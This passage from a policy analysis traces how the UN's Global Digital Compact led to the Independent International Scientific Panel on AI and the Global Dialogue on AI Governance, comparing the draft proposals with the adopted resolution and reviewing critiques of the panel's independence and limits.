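The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), had less opportunity to shape the text because it came out only days before the Summit. It recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund, all of which had been in the zero draft since April. The report did matter for funding, since member states asked the Secretary-General to take the Advisory Body's advice on a fund into account.

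The Advisory Body invited comments on its interim report, and some organisations published theirs, such as the think tank CEP in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). There is no known record of input from the Simon Institute.

### Criticism of the Compact

Many critics of the adopted Compact think it is too vague. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* says that successive revisions loosened the wording so that every delegation could accept it. It also reports complaints that the goals are not grounded firmly enough in international human rights law. The digital policy researcher Alison Gillwald likewise argued on TechCentral that some compromises had weakened the final version.

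Defenders of the Compact emphasise how many countries agreed to it. In *Global Digital Compact*, Gill (2024), the Secretary-General's technology envoy, called the Compact the "first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI. Bremmer and Schaake, who both sat on the Advisory Body's executive committee, saw it as a sign that countries can still cooperate despite their rivalries. All three had worked on the UN's AI efforts, so they had some interest in presenting the outcome as a success.

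Their answer doesn't really address the criticism, because countries can all agree to a text because it requires little of them. The Compact is not legally binding, and the early warnings and the $100 million target were dropped from its AI section during drafting. But the UN acted on it despite the vague wording, and less than a year later the General Assembly had settled the terms of both the panel and the dialogue.

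## The institute and the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI

When member states adopted the Compact, they left most of the design of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue for later. They still had to decide who would choose the experts, how many there would be, how independent they would be of governments and companies, how often they would report, and how their findings would reach the dialogue.

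Governments are more likely to act on a report they helped to write, but their involvement slows the work and lets them soften findings they dislike. The usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where scientists write the reports and representatives of 195 governments then approve the summary line by line. The findings feed directly into national policies, but each round takes five to seven years, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024). A report on AI that took that long would be out of date before it appeared.

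### Earlier proposals for a panel

The idea of an IPCC for AI is older than the Simon Institute. In 2018 France and Canada announced an International Panel on AI, which they later renamed the Global Partnership on AI. The following year *Making Sense of Artificial Intelligence* (Kohler, Oberholzer and Zahn 2019), written for the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus, urged Switzerland to support a panel inside the UN. Governments would nominate the scientists, who would work in three main groups and report regularly. The panel would decide by qualified majority, so a single country could not block decisions. The paper proposed the panel partly because nobody collected basic facts about AI. For example, no institution continuously tracked how much computing power the world had or where it was.

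In October 2023 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published another proposal modelled on the IPCC, this time for a panel on AI safety. Stauffer and Seifert joined the discussion a year later as two of the 24 authors of the paper by Pouget and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop that Carnegie and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative ran in July 2024. The group argued that no single body could be fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to every government. It recommended two reports:

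- **A UN report** would appear every few years, and governments would help to write it. It would cover the benefits of AI as well as the risks, because many countries worry more about missing out on the technology than about its dangers.
- **An independent report** would appear at least once a year and deal only with the risks of the most advanced systems. Scientists would control the text, and a body outside the UN would host the work. The candidates were the OECD, the International Science Council and the network of national AI safety institutes.

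Pouget and colleagues warned against having scientists write the UN's report without governments. They thought the UN might dilute the content on risk and still lose the political support that government involvement brings. If there could be only one process, they considered a UN-led scientific report the most workable option. The paper is limited evidence of what the institute's founders thought, since it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every point.

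### What the institute wanted

The institute stated its aims most clearly in the Luma invitation from early 2025. It wanted support from the United States and China, and a panel that could "rapidly build consensus on emerging capabilities and risks" and give governments evidence to base their talks on. Speed was not a strength of the UN report that Pouget and colleagues had proposed. The founders may never have agreed with that part of the paper, or they may have changed their minds once it was clear that the UN would set up only one panel.

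The institute also wrote a report on how to structure the panel and the dialogue, according to Digital Watch's profile, but the profile does not describe the recommendations. The GenAI Collective told guests at an event in Washington that the institute was "supporting" the panel. The event probably took place in early 2025, before the panel existed, so "supporting" presumably meant helping to set it up. Neither description includes the institute's views on who should pick the experts, how many there should be or how to keep them independent. There is no known submission from the institute to the UN's written consultation in February 2025.

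The Simon Institute commented on the Advisory Body's interim report, which had recommended a panel. *AI Governance Beyond 2025*, a student report from the Geneva Graduate Institute (Goel, Nilkanth and Singh, 2025), lists the Simon Institute's response among its references. It apparently draws on that response to criticise the Advisory Body for saying little about how its new mechanisms would work with existing institutions or about the imbalance of power between states and large technology companies.

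### The zero draft and the Oxford proposal

In November 2024 the president of the General Assembly chose Héctor Gómez of Spain and Maritza Chan of Costa Rica to lead the negotiation. They held the first meeting on 17 January 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). Outside groups could send written comments between 1 and 21 February and attend a consultation on 18 February (United Nations, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, timetable). ECNL (2025), a non-profit in The Hague that works on the legal environment for civil society, wanted a panel of 50 to 100 members. On 28 February the co-facilitators sent delegations a paper on where governments seemed to agree, and on 19 March they issued the zero draft.

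They proposed two committees. The General Assembly would elect 40 people to an advisory committee, where they would serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 people to an expert committee, which would choose the research areas, set up working groups and oversee everything the panel published. The experts would have to disclose any interests that might affect their independence. They would produce one report a year and present their findings to the Global Dialogue.

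Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), who all work at Oxford or with its AI Governance Initiative, responded to this draft in April with *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. They kept an expert committee of 15 to 20 people but wanted 40 member states, rather than 40 individuals, to sit above it. The states would approve the annual report and the Secretary-General's choice of experts. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds majority.

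The two-thirds rule was meant to give governments a stake in the report without letting any one of them delay it, as can happen when everyone must agree. If all 40 states voted, 27 would have to support a change. The same rule applied to approving the report, so 14 states could have blocked it.

Morse and colleagues were stricter about who could serve as an expert. They would have barred from the main committee anyone who currently worked for a government or a company, or earned significant consulting fees from one. Each of the four working groups, however, could include up to three people with ties to industry. Companies and civil society groups would each have an advisory council. This is a sensible arrangement, because the people who know most about the newest systems often work for the companies that build them.

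Morse and colleagues thanked Kevin Kohler, the first author of the foraus paper, among others, for comments on their proposal. Kohler is based in Geneva and has worked at the World Economic Forum, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Kevin Kohler*. Neither that profile nor the one Kohler wrote for the EA Forum mentions the Simon Institute. The two proposals are useful for comparison, but they are not evidence of the institute's views.

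### From the zero draft to the resolution

Delegations went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May. The co-facilitators then issued four revisions, on 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be from them, but its independence from large technology companies had wide support.

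Outside groups had little formal part in this stage. After February, the UN's timetable lists only one event for them, an information session on 2 April. By mid-June, some were worried about the direction of the talks. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) said the first revision made important improvements but questioned whether the panel and the dialogue would be transparent, effective and grounded in human rights.

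The General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 on 26 August 2025 by consensus, without a vote, as Mishra and Manger (2025) reported in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. The main choices changed as follows:

| Choice | Zero draft | Oxford proposal | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the experts | Secretary-General; General Assembly elects the advisers | Secretary-General proposes, 40 states approve | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints |
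| Size | 20 experts and 40 advisers | 15 to 20 experts, plus working groups | 40 experts |
| Ties to governments and companies | Experts disclose their interests | No current ties on the main committee | People with such backgrounds can serve |
| Reports | One a year | One a year, with working-group reports in between | One a year, plus optional briefs on particular subjects |
| Link to the dialogue | Panel presents its findings | Annual report timed for the dialogue | Panel presents its annual report |

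Member states merged the two committees into one and combined the two ways of choosing their members. Governments got a say in who writes the report but do not approve its text. This arrangement resembles the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had thought that model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions. But the yearly report fits the institute's wish for a panel that could work quickly.

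The panel also briefs the General Assembly up to twice a year. Member states decided to hold the dialogue alongside existing UN events, which saves delegations a trip. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, quotes the clause that placed the 2026 meeting in Geneva, alongside ITU's AI for Good summit. The 2027 meeting will be in New York.

### The panel's members and first report

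More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel, and Guterres recommended 40 of them. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote. Its opposition set back the institute's stated aim of a panel that both the United States and China would support.

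The members come from all five of the UN's regions and from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Bengio also led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which the British government commissioned in 2023. Pouget and colleagues wanted an independent body to continue that report alongside the UN's work, and suggested sharing experts as one way to coordinate the two.

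The panel released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, within five months of the appointments. It warned that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), it also found that two countries hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. Kohler and colleagues had complained in 2019 that no institution was tracking this kind of figure. The panel does no original research, so it still depends on others to collect the data.

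The first full report is due in 2027. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University explained in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) that comparing one year with the next will be difficult. One database lists some 1,600 AI risks. Unless the panel measures the same things each year, nobody will be able to tell whether policies are working. Fournier-Tombs expected the panel to start with worldwide risks, but a worldwide assessment cannot show whether a particular country's law protects people.

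The panel would need national data for that. An outside observatory could assess each country using the same measures, much as the UN already does for the risk of famine. This makes countries comparable but costs a lot. Or governments could assess themselves and report the results, as they do to the World Health Organization on epidemics. That is cheaper for the UN, and national bodies know their own circumstances, but some reports would be late, incomplete or hard to compare.

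### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, safety, and human rights and oversight.

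The organisers had received over 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, which means helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure. Most other groups put safety first. Many of the governments the Simon Institute tries to persuade are therefore more immediately concerned with capacity-building than with frontier AI. The United States took part only at working level, and a White House adviser spoke for it.

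The dialogue's main product was a summary that its co-chairs published after the meeting. It describes the discussions and areas where views were converging, such as closing gaps in access to AI and protecting children, but it doesn't commit any government to act. The Simon Institute had helped prepare negotiators, but it has no known role in choosing the experts, writing the preliminary report or organising the Geneva meeting.

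### Evidence and discussion without enforcement

Neither body can inspect an AI company, stop a dangerous project or make rules. Goel and colleagues described the UN's work on AI in general as largely facilitative and lacking in technical capacity. Their study included only three interviews, but the terms of the panel and the dialogue support the description.

Supporters reply that governments need shared evidence before they can agree on rules. Fournier-Tombs called technical consensus a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI. Pouget and colleagues cited climate change, biodiversity and radiation as subjects on which shared scientific understanding came before progress, but accepted that it did not guarantee cooperation. The climate example is less encouraging for the AI panel because governments have not committed to its reports as they have to the IPCC's. They approve the IPCC's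 summaries themselves, which makes the findings harder for them to disown.

The main argument for the dialogue is that it is open to all countries. CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* called it a "unique universal forum" for decisions that currently get little democratic debate between countries. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, a co-lead of the Geneva session on safety described a single process in which the panel gathers evidence and the dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. There was little chance of this in 2026, because delegations received the panel's report only five days before the dialogue.

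The value of the panel's evidence depends on its independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not shown how it secures its independence from states or industry. Their concern is reasonable because the Secretary-General selects the members, governments appoint them, and some come from the private sector, though this doesn't prove that anyone influenced the findings.

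Others object to how the panel deals with responsibility and power. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* criticised the report for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, even though the panel traced most harm to design and deployment decisions. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argued more broadly that the UN recognises the concentration of AI power while helping to entrench it.

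The panel's leaders have been open about the problem. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reported that Bengio said at the Geneva meeting that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI. But member states had asked the panel for evidence, not policy prescriptions, so it could hardly have offered a remedy. The criticism applies more strongly to the governments at the dialogue, which were free to propose one.

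The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, considers the panel redundant because UNESCO and ITU already cover the same ground. There is some overlap, and Bengio's earlier report also covers part of the same science. But only about 30 countries had representatives advising on that report, and Britain alone set its procedures. The UN panel gives the other governments a say in who assesses the evidence, which many of them previously lacked.
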